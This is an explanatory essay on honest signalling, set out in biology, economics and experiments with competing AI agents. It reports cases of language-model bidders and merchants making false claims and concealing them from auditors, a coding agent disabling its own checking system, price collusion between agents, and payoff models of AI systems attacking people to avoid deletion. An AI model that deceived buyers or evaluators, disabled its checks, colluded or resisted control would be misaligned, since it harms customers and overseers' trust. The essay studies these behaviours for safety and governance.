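A signal can also stay honest because it is harder for liars to send. The economist Michael Spence explained this in 1973 using education. In one of his examples, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a diploma and 1 to everyone else. The diploma raises pay by 1, but the effort of earning it offsets 0.75 of that gain for an able worker and would outweigh it, at 1.5, for a less able one. Only able workers therefore earn the diploma, so employers can trust it even if the course taught nothing useful.

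In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a different explanation for honest signals in animals. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces its history. Zahavi argued that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because the burden threatens the male's survival. He later claimed that signals evolve to be wasteful and that this waste makes them honest. Many biologists objected until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and presented it as a vindication of Zahavi. In Grafen's model, a bigger display harms a weak male more than a strong one.

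Penn and Számadó reply that Grafen's model supports a second hypothesis that Zahavi proposed in 1977, rather than the handicap idea. In this hypothesis, males adjust their displays to their condition and to how much display they can sustain. Grafen's males stay honest because display burdens some of them more than others, and selection favours those that display efficiently. Spence's diplomas depend on the same kind of difference. Evidence from real peacocks also counts against the handicap idea. Males with longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones, according to research that Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) cite in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

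The same paper gives a mathematical proof that waste is unnecessary. Suppose an animal of quality q uses a signal to ask for an amount z of some resource, such as food from a parent, and the other party does best to give it the amount ẑ. When costs and benefits simply add up, the signaller's fitness near the honest request is roughly:

**w ≈ B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)²**

B(ẑ) is the benefit of receiving ẑ. D(q) is the honest signal's own effect on fitness, which can be positive or negative, and ε measures how sharply fitness falls when the animal asks for too much or too little. If ε is positive, the animal does best to ask for exactly ẑ. D(q) doesn't contain z, so it has no effect on that choice. An honest signal can therefore lower fitness, leave it unchanged or even raise it by itself. The terms don't separate as cleanly when losses and gains in fitness multiply, but honest signals that leave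 fitness unchanged or raise it are still possible. The proof shows that honesty can be stable once it exists, but not that a population will ever reach it.

Számadó, Samu and Takács tested the two explanations with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer secretly made a sender "high quality" or "low quality". The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender 1,200 forints. Receivers did well if they paid high-quality senders and refused low-quality ones.

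| Extra cost of the stronger symbol | Senders who signalled honestly | Receivers who decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for everyone | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

Some high-quality senders paid 100 forints to use the stronger symbol, some used it for free and some received 100 forints for using it. These differences in price did not significantly affect honesty, contrary to the handicap theory. Even with the best trade-off, receivers were wrong 42% of the time, so people may need many rounds to learn what a new signal means.

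### A bond that only reliable agents will post

AI agents could create the right trade-off with a bond, a deposit that an agent's operator loses if the agent fails. Suppose a job pays 10, a reliable agent fails 5% of the time and an unreliable one fails 40% of the time. An agent that fails still keeps the fee, but its operator loses a bond of B. The reliable agent earns 10 − 0.05B on average, which is positive if B is below 200. The unreliable agent earns 10 − 0.4B on average, which is positive only if B is below 25. Any bond between 25 and 200 therefore attracts only the reliable agent.

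| Bond | Reliable agent's expected earnings | Unreliable agent's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 7.5 | −10.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | −30.0 |
| 250 | −2.5 | −90.0 |

The client doesn't need to know which agent is which, and the reliable agent doesn't need to waste anything. With a bond of 50, the reliable agent forfeits 2.5 per job on average. If the client raises the fee to 13, the reliable agent earns 10.5, more than it would without a bond, while the unreliable agent still loses 7. The client recovers most of the extra fee from forfeited bonds. Posting the bond is still an honest signal, even though the reliable agent now profits from it.

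### Arms races and mimicry

Where nothing keeps signals honest, deceivers may improve their imitations while receivers improve their defences, in what biologists call an arms race. Reed warblers have evolved to reject eggs that don't look like their own, and the cuckoos that use their nests have evolved eggs that closely resemble a warbler's. In some host species, egg patterns vary greatly between females, which makes them harder to imitate. Dunnocks lay plain blue eggs but rarely reject a cuckoo's speckled one, perhaps because cuckoos began using their nests too recently for a defence to evolve.

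Defences can also backfire. Suppose a warbler lays four eggs, and a visiting cuckoo replaces one of them with its own. If the warbler always throws out the oddest-looking egg, and a cuckoo's egg always looks oddest, it keeps three of its own eggs whether or not a cuckoo came. If it throws out nothing, it raises four chicks if no cuckoo came and none of its own if one did. Throwing out an egg is therefore better only if cuckoos visit more than a quarter of nests. Cuckoos do best while they are rare, because the defence becomes worthwhile as they spread.

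Mimicry generally becomes less effective as it becomes more common. Harmless hoverflies benefit from looking like wasps because birds avoid striped insects that might sting. If most striped insects were hoverflies, birds would benefit from eating them, and the stripes would stop protecting both hoverflies and wasps.

False claims by AI agents should follow a similar pattern. If checking a claim costs a buyer $1 and believing a false one costs $20, checking is worthwhile once more than 5% of claims are false. Below that level, liars profit because enough agents are honest that buyers do better to trust claims without checking. Deception may therefore persist at a modest level, and cheaper checking lowers that level. If a check cost $0.10, it would be worthwhile once more than 0.5% of claims were false. But an AI agent can rewrite its claims as soon as buyers change what they check, whereas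 cuckoos need many generations to match a new egg pattern.

### Robots that evolved to mislead one another

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated robots that started with no signalling system and evolved one over 500 generations. Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots. Robots gained points at a food source and lost them at a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could also switch on a blue light without directly losing points, but a robot that attracted others to the food risked being crowded out, because only eight could feed at once. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's genes set the network's 30 connection strengths.

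The researchers compared colonies of identical robots with colonies of unrelated ones. They also varied whether the next generation came from the best 20% of individual robots or the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, and ran each again with the blue lights disabled.

In three of the four combinations, working lights helped colonies find food. When robots were identical and the best colonies reproduced, robots evolved to light up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. Signalling near food was more effective, scoring an average of 260 compared with 197. But populations that signalled near poison didn't switch during the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response would have disrupted communication.

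The exception was colonies of unrelated robots that competed as individuals. In all 20 runs, these robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 runs other robots were still attracted to the light. The researchers suggest that robots at first lit up at random, so most of the light came from the crowd around the food and was worth following. Lighting up elsewhere then drew competitors away. These colonies did worse than those with no lights. Attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which suggests that the robots were slowly evolving not to follow it.

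Either close kinship or competition between whole colonies was therefore enough to make signals useful. AI agents that run on the same weights, or that a company copies as a team, are in a similar position to the cooperative robots. Agents from rival lineages that compete individually for customers are more like the deceptive robots.

Competing robots can also gain by hiding information, as Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) found in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*. Their robots quickly evolved to find food while still shining at random, so the light from robots crowded around the food revealed where it was. Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark near food. After about 500 generations, around 60% never lit up there, but around 10% usually did, according to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. A third of the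 robots were strongly attracted to the light, and another third avoided it.

Concealment never became complete because it was less useful once most robots did it. When most robots stayed dark near food, light carried little information about where food was. Selection against robots that still lit up there was therefore weak, and mutations kept the behaviour in the population.

### Language models that compete for buyers

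Language models, unlike these robots, learn about deception from human writing. *Evolving Deception*, by Ying and colleagues, used 50 bidding scenarios. In each, a client described a job, and two bidding agents received private profiles of their real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client agent chose the winner from the bidders' statements alone, and an auditing agent compared those statements with the profiles. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, while six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the bidders. After a session, a bidder reflected on it and rewrote its instructions once.

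The table shows averages across the six models.

| | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of deception, before rewriting | 6% | 88% | 48% |
| Permission to deceive, before rewriting | 7% | 94% | 67% |
| No mention of deception, after rewriting | 37% | 94% | 63% |

Bidders lied in most sessions from the start, so the experiment shows deception becoming more frequent, not emerging among honest agents. It also doesn't show that more frequent lying won the contracts, because permission to deceive increased the share of turns with false claims even more than rewriting the instructions did, but barely changed the win rate. The rewritten instructions must have made bids more persuasive in some other way, perhaps through better-chosen lies.

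Some bidders were guided to reflect on honest strategies instead. Gemini then won every contract, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, compared with under four when it reflected without guidance. Strategies from deception-guided reflection also transferred better. Gemini and Qwen used them to win in all nine new scenarios, whereas Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won in 67%. Unlike a real strength, which has to match what the client needs, a vague boast suits almost any job.

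Signalling theory would predict widespread lying here. The client couldn't check any claims, and the simulation ended before the winner had to do the work, so a false promise carried no penalty.

Training can make a model less truthful even if nobody asks it to lie. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the model to stay truthful throughout.

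| Share of outputs with the problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Most of these rates started low and rose, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate. One sales pitch claimed that a watch case was silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. When the simulated audience was defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, the average change in election disinformation was close to zero.

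El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Misrepresentation had risen by only about three pitches in a thousand, so it can't explain most of that advantage. The false claims look like a side effect of training for appeal, so a developer might be able to remove them without losing many customers.

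Competition can make deception much worse. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, where language models wrote the listings. Merchants rarely invented features when their products were distinctive, but often did when rivals sold nearly the same thing. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features they added were false, despite an instruction to be honest. Rewording the instruction didn't reliably help.

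### Deceiving buyers, rivals and evaluators

AI buyers may offer little protection against AI sellers. Yang and colleagues asked four models to choose between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. With a single invented feature, the model that chose the false listing least often still chose it 80% of the time, and two others chose it at least 95% of the time. A buyer that treats every extra feature as a benefit rewards whichever seller invents the most. It could protect itself by giving no weight to claims it can't verify, but it would then miss some real advantages.

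Misleading a rival doesn't necessarily hurt customers, and may even save them money if an agent bluffs about how low it can go in a price war. Rivals also have a reason to expose one another's lies to buyers. In one version of Ying and colleagues' experiment, bidders could challenge each other before the client decided, but false claims remained common, appearing in 80–92% of sessions when the instructions didn't mention deception. A challenge does little good if the client can't tell which bidder is right.

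Deceiving an evaluator does the most damage, because evaluators help decide which systems get copied. A false test result can mislead every customer who relies on it, whereas a false listing leads to a single bad purchase. The coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine deceived an evaluator in this sense when it disabled its own checking system, whether or not it had anything to gain.

Evaluators could ask agents whether they have lied, but asking may fail when it is most needed. After neutral or honesty-guided reflection, Ying and colleagues' bidders acknowledged every case of deception that the auditor found. After reflection that encouraged deception, Gemini acknowledged only 67% of cases and Qwen 70%.

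### Which signals could work for software agents?

**Track records.** Marketplaces can lower a seller's rating when buyers complain, but honest sellers also get complaints by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that allows for this:

**P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)**

P is the reputation a seller loses in one round, D is its complaint rate, and τ is a threshold slightly above the rate an honest seller would expect. The constant c sets the severity of the penalty. The seller's current reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, whose claims buyers check less carefully. The researchers set λ to 3.6, so for the same excess complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a flat penalty with no threshold.

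The penalty reduced liars' sales without making them more truthful. Merchants invented fewer features only when the program also prompted them, after their rating fell, to reconsider what they had changed. When this reminder stayed in memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had lied most. Without that memory, merchants went back to lying when their ratings recovered. In a real market, selection might also reduce lying, as operators replace agents that are losing sales.

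A careful liar could keep the number of complaints against it just below the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that a liar that did this perfectly would still mislead about 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When told to try this, the models they tested exceeded the threshold and lost their ratings, but more capable models might not. A patient agent could also behave well on small jobs and cheat on a large one. The threat of losing a good record worth 100 in future business can't deter an agent from cheating on a job where cheating would bring in 500.

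An outside auditor can test claims that customers can't. Developers can cheat by training an agent for the test, making it behave differently when it recognises one, or replacing it afterwards. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, can show that the weights in use are the ones the auditor tested, but it would have to cover the prompt and tools too. Developers who choose and pay their own auditors may favour lenient ones, so competition between auditors could lower standards. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors at random.

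**Readable code.** Publishing the program around a model can prove what the agent cannot do. If the program contains no command for transferring money and the agent has no other access to the account, a client doesn't have to trust its intentions. This resembles an index signal. Some researchers have studied games in which agents read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Reading the model's weights is much less useful, because nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from them. An operator might also publish one program and run another. Even an agent with no access to an account could persuade an employee by email to make the transfer.

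**Bonds.** A bond doesn't require anyone to understand how the agent works, and it can partly replace legal liability when an operator is out of a court's reach. But it has to be larger than what the agent could gain by failing on purpose. A bond of 50 won't stop an agent from stealing data worth 100. Clients might also falsely report failures to collect the bond, so a neutral party should hold the money and settle disputes. A small developer with a reliable agent may be unable to afford the deposit, while a rich developer with a worse agent can afford it.

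The greatest weakness of a bond is that an agent can hide its failures. Suppose that, in the earlier example, clients notice all of the reliable agent's failures but only a tenth of the unreliable agent's, because the unreliable agent is better at making bad work look finished. The unreliable agent then forfeits its bond on 4% of jobs and the reliable agent on 5%. Any bond large enough to keep out the unreliable agent also keeps out the reliable one, and a bond between 200 and 250 attracts only the unreliable agent.

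## Whether property rights and law make competition between agents beneficial

A bond deters cheating only if someone trustworthy holds the money and decides who gets it. Courts do this for much of human trade. They also protect property and make people pay for the damage they cause, which changes which behaviour is profitable.

Suppose an agent owns computing time worth 10. It can use the time now or invest it in a project that will be worth 15 next month. A rival can try to steal the finished project, using up resources worth 2 whether or not it succeeds. If theft succeeds more than a third of the time, the investment is worth less than 10 on average, so the agent won't invest and there will be nothing to steal. If theft succeeds less than 13% of the time, the rival can expect to steal less than 2, so it does better not to try. Between those rates, both investing and trying to steal are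 worthwhile on average.

Enforceable contracts let the agent sell the project before finishing it, because the buyer can't take delivery and then refuse to pay. Liability protects outsiders who never agreed to the contract. If the project would also destroy a stranger's data worth 8, an agent that has to pay for the damage will abandon the project.

Insecure property can also deter third parties from doing business. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated everything its victims owned. Foreigners who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants.

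### Trading instead of fighting

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that the law gives future AI systems no protection. An AI system can't own anything or sue anyone, and its owner may delete it at will. They consider systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead and have some goals that their owners don't share. The owner gains by replacing such a system with a more obedient one, which gives the system a reason to escape human control first. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good. The AI system's payoff comes first in each cell.

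| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI system wouldn't help, because it already expects deletion.

A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose that when people exploit the system, the right guarantees it 1,500 and leaves them with 3,500. The system then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone for 3,000. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion and keep more than 3,000 to make exploitation worthwhile, and 3,999 isn't enough for both. People might also withdraw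 the right later, since honouring it makes them poorer.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, all of which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But the two sides could make small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. Each side gets a payoff of 3 from a completed deal and 1 if nothing changes hands. An attack can happen only once, but the deals can be repeated indefinitely, so after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

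Some evidence from human conflicts supports this. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the countries of Europe traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war. None of these cases involved a side that was about to become far more capable than the other.

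### When courts are unreliable

Without a court, each small deal is also a prisoner's dilemma, because a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5. With a court, that buyer has to pay for the goods and cover some legal costs, and gets only 2. Salib and Goldstein compare these two cases, but a real court would sometimes fail to enforce a contract. The last column below shows the buyer's average payoff if the court enforces 60% of broken contracts.

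| | No court | Perfect court | 60% enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Buyer cheats an honest seller | 5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Buyer pays a seller who cheats | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Both cheat | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the court enforces a share p of broken contracts, cheating an honest seller earns 5 − 3p on average. Honesty earns 3, so it is better only if p is above two-thirds. If p is below one half, cheating is better whatever the other side does, so everyone cheats and gets 1, the same as if nobody had traded.

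When enforcement is between one half and two-thirds, cheats do well among honest traders but badly among other cheats, so both persist. At 60% enforcement, replicator dynamics leads to a population that is half honest and half dishonest, in which everyone earns 2.1 per deal. The two sides would then need 2,381 deals to earn more from trade than from an attack.

Courts may find it hard to enforce two-thirds of broken contracts between AI agents. They can't collect from an agent that has spent its money or started again under another name, and hardly anyone sues over a two-dollar deal. Higher damages could make up for weak enforcement. If a cheat had to pay its victim another 3, honesty would be the better choice once courts enforced a third of broken contracts. But the cheat must have something to pay with, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to own property.

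### How long would the peace last?

The figure of 1,667 deals depends on the model's questionable assumption that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it had already earned from trade. Salib and Goldstein's appendix has a shorter version in which each deal is worth 4 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 10. After three deals each side has 12, so neither would have gained by attacking. But if an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, attacking in the third round would give it 18.

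Peace would then depend only on future deals. At 3 per deal, they are worth more than 5,000 in total only if the chance that the relationship ends after any given deal is below 0.06%. That limit is about 20% a year for partners that trade every day and about 3% a year for partners that trade once a week. An AI system that expects a newer version to replace it within months would have little reason to keep the peace.

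Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If future trade is worth 5,100, each side must be at least 91% sure that the other won't attack. If it is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AI systems rights early, while they are weak enough for people to dominate. Agreeing to trade with them instead would be a credible sign of peaceful intentions.

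Salib and Goldstein largely accept the objection that law binds only those it can punish. They say people can control weak systems without giving them rights, and they write of overwhelmingly powerful ones, "We are dead either way." Their argument applies to the systems in between, which could do great harm but could also lose a war. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each side more than 40%.

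They think this middle range is wide, because even a very capable AI would have to win before people could destroy the resources it wanted. They suggest preparing a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. But their model treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. If a thousand independent systems each had a 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one attacked would be 63%.

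Another objection is that people may have little left to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose repairing a server with its own robot takes computing time that would otherwise earn an AI system $50, and a person will do the repair for $20. The system saves $30 by hiring the person, even if the robot is faster. But if computing time became so cheap that the repair used up only $5 in earnings, the person would have to work for less than $5. Comparative advantage can therefore guarantee people work, but the wage may be too low to live on.

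Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a worse case, in which energy limits AI. Keeping people alive would then use energy that AI needs, and AI would do better to seize that energy than to trade.

AI systems could also come to own most of the world's wealth. If they started with 1% and their wealth grew by 30% a year while people's grew by 3%, they would own half after about 20 years. People would be 80% richer than at the start, but much less able to win a conflict. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as not buying weapons or political influence and not improving their own abilities without human oversight. Keeping AI systems as property wouldn't prevent wealth from concentrating, because their earnings would go to the companies that own them.

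The greater danger is that AI systems could use their property to buy copies of themselves. At present, an agent's earnings go to its owner, who decides whether to copy it. An agent that kept its earnings could rent computers and pay someone to run copies on them. Agents that spent everything on copying themselves would then multiply faster than those that spent money on anything else. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to reproduce without oversight, and their proposal probably depends on that ban more than on any of the rights it would grant. Without the ban, which agents were copied would depend on their success in the market rather than on their owners' decisions.

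Finally, people may find it hard to revoke AI systems' rights once those systems are part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to revoke them after a frightening event, such as a failed takeover. But AI systems can build up wealth without any such event. The reply also weakens their main argument, since rights that people can easily revoke give an AI system little assurance that it won't be deleted.

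### Liable owners and law-abiding agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties without any rights. In high-stakes work, especially in government, the law would require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. The paper calls the alternative an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that obeys the law only when this serves its owner, much as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit to avoid getting caught. The selective cheater that padded bills only when clients weren't checking was a henchman in this sense.

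Human employees have a reason to refuse a criminal order because they could go to prison. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues' point that the law on acting for others developed on the assumption that agents remain accountable for their own violations. An AI agent isn't accountable in this way, so its owner can more easily profit from harm to others.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for henchmen, because every legal limit on an agent also limits what its owner can gain. Customers may not insist on safety either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, which hasn't come true, that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

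Making owners liable would reduce the demand, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose an agent commits a fraud that earns its owner 100,000 and costs the victims 500,000. If the victims can prove their case one time in ten, the owner can expect to pay 50,000 in damages and still profit. Damages of more than a million would make the fraud unprofitable for an owner who could pay them. But if the owner runs the agent through a shell company with 200,000 in assets, the expected loss is at most 20,000. O'Keefe and colleagues add that legal immunity often protects governments and officials from such lawsuits.

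They therefore want developers to show that agents for high-stakes uses follow the law before deployment. If an agent refuses to commit a crime, nobody has to catch it. They also suggest technical barriers to keep henchmen off large computing facilities, which would directly reduce the henchmen's fitness.

Law-following design depends on developers being able to build a lasting respect for the law into an agent and to test for it. It restrains agents that are loyal to a dishonest owner. Salib and Goldstein assume that developers will sometimes fail to give an agent the goals they intend, so their proposal for AI rights is meant for agents that aren't loyal to anyone. A henchman that recognises a test would defeat law-following design, and AI rights would do little to stop it from defrauding strangers for its owner.

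Existing law may also be a poor guide to what agents should do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, if a million agents each reserved ten restaurant tables and canceled nine, they could make reservations useless. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, so they are hard to apply to software.

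### Keeping order without a state

For most of their history, people lived together without courts or police. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Christopher Boehm, the anthropologist whose work Hendrycks uses to argue that predatory people survive punishment, explained how foraging societies stayed fairly equal. When someone tried to dominate the group, the others united against him. They usually began with ridicule or disobedience, but they sometimes drove the bully out or killed him. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, a man named /Twi had killed three people before his community ambushed him. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined them in spearing the body, so that everyone shared responsibility.

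Such coalitions work because several armed people can overpower even the strongest individual. A coalition of AI systems could likewise restrain a rogue system if no single system is stronger than the rest combined. It would fail if one system improved too quickly for the others to respond.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that executions of this kind domesticated our species. Over many thousands of years, he says, groups killed men prone to violent outbursts, and the survivors left calmer descendants. He supports this partly with the smaller faces and other physical changes that people seem to share with domesticated animals. That evidence is indirect, and the dispute over the farm foxes weakens it.

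If Wrangham is right, the executions selected against hot-tempered men but spared those who could plan a killing with others, since the planners carried out the executions. Policing among AI systems could similarly remove systems that misbehave openly and keep those that are good at forming coalitions, including coalitions against people.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied more peaceful arrangements in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Some communities had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without exhausting them, although each user could gain by taking too much. Ostrom identified eight features that the lasting arrangements had in common:

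- It is clear who may use the resource and where its limits are.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can help to change the rules.
- Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply and quickly.
- Outside authorities let them organise themselves.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups nested within larger ones.

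Good monitoring can take little effort. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers take turns using the water, so the next farmer in line has a reason to watch the one before. Agents that share a computing cluster could monitor their queue in the same way. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, which anyone could check by counting cows. A limit on AI agents is harder to check if one agent can pose as many.

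Successful cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it. In 1483 the villagers of Törbel barred outsiders who bought land there from using the common pasture. If AI agents make the rules for a resource they share, they could exclude people in the same way.

Hendrycks proposes a coalition of AI systems to restrain selfish ones. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. Such a coalition could act at the speed of the systems it polices, which no human court can do. But systems that can coordinate against a rogue AI can also collude against people, a danger Hendrycks recognises.

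People could reduce this danger by keeping control of the coalition's computers and by including systems with different weights and training. Suppose five members each have an 80% chance of reporting a plot. The chance that nobody reports it is about 0.03% if they decide independently, but 20% if they are copies that always make the same decision. However, making the members more independent also makes cooperation harder, because systems with similar weights and training work together most easily.

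### When agents cooperate against their customers

Price collusion is a smaller and better-documented example of the same danger. Suppose two sellers pay 2 for each unit of a product and together sell 100 − 10 × price units. At a price of 4, they sell 60 units and earn 120, while buyers gain 180, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they paid. At a price of 6, the sellers earn 160 and the buyers gain 80, so the higher price gives the sellers 40 more and the buyers 100 less.

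In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two agents running on GPT-5.2 competed in a similar market for 30 rounds at a time. Each sold one product, could see the other's prices but not its costs or profits, and was told to maximise its user's profit. They couldn't message each other. Even with no further guidance, they charged more than the competitive price.

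Another language model, the adviser, then used the results from four such markets to rewrite the strategic advice that both agents shared. It did this three times. The agents' prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn if one company owned both products. The same happened in four markets that the adviser hadn't seen. The advice was to avoid matching the other agent's price exactly and to raise one's own price when the other's rose. Tian had forbidden the adviser to mention specific prices or to use the advice for secret messages.

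Total profit didn't change significantly, so the experiment shows that collusion became more stable, but not that it cost buyers more. The adviser also aimed to raise the two agents' combined profit, much as a company does when it copies whole teams instead of the best individual. Real competitors don't usually share an adviser, but they might in effect if they bought the same pricing software.

The threat of retaliation, which protects cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, can also help sellers collude to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), strategies written by the small model GPT-5 mini played a repeated pricing game against one another. Two of the six strategies selected for comparison were stable and earned nearly as much as perfect collusion would allow. Most of the model's strategies resembled a grim trigger, which keeps prices high until the other seller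 undercuts and then never cooperates again. An even smaller model, GPT-5 nano, mostly settled on the competitive price.

Better contracts between agents wouldn't help the buyers, and could hurt them if courts enforced price-fixing agreements, which courts generally refuse to do. But competition law deals mainly with agreements, and Tian's agents never made one. An agent that follows the law might therefore still keep prices high.

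Market designers may help where courts can't. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues classify markets for AI agents by whether people designed them or they arose by accident, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily money and disturbances pass between them and the human economy. They expect that without deliberate action, a vast and highly permeable market will emerge by accident.

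In a sealed market, agents could trade in a currency that is worthless outside. A crash there couldn't spread, and successful agents couldn't use their earnings to rent outside computers to run copies of themselves. But the agents couldn't do much useful work, since tasks like booking a flight take real money. A daily limit on withdrawals would allow ordinary purchases while slowing the spread of crashes and copies. Tomašev and colleagues also consider auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, so that rich users can't outbid everyone else. More capable agents would still get more from the same budget.

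A market's designers can also easily misjudge what their rules will reward. In Pilgrim and colleagues' work, for example, charging for tokens made the agents inaccurate. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes testing rules in simulated economies, where firms and households adapt to each change, before using them in real ones. A test of a pricing market would have to measure what buyers pay as well as what sellers earn, and run long enough for the sellers to learn to collude.

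## What happens when populations of AI agents compete in experiments

Researchers have begun to put populations of AI agents into simulated markets and games to see which traits spread. A trait can spread through selection, when successful agents replace unsuccessful ones, but agents may also work out which behaviour succeeds (strategy) or copy others' behaviour (imitation). In a small population, luck can also decide whose copies survive, which biologists call drift. The experiments on deceptive bidding, audience-seeking models and price collusion changed agents by rewriting their instructions or retraining them, so they don't show the effects of selection.

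### A market that leaves no room for strategy

The arithmetic markets of Pilgrim and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of selection. The agents received no feedback to adjust to, so the population could change only when newcomers replaced bankrupt agents.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 for every token an agent wrote. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right only 37% of the time, so they lost an average of 215 a round, enough to use up their starting money in about five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per problem, but the first agents used about 310. By the end, accuracy was 94% in the market with fines and 10% in the market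 with token charges.

Selection might not be the only cause of these changes, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworded the prompts and might have tended to make them longer and more careful. In the neutral version, where success didn't affect which agents were copied, accuracy ended at 67%. This differs significantly from the result in either market, so selection did affect accuracy in both. The evidence that selection affected token use is weaker. Token use rose from 312 to 443 in the market with fines, but it also reached 383 in the neutral version, and the difference between those final figures could be due to chance.

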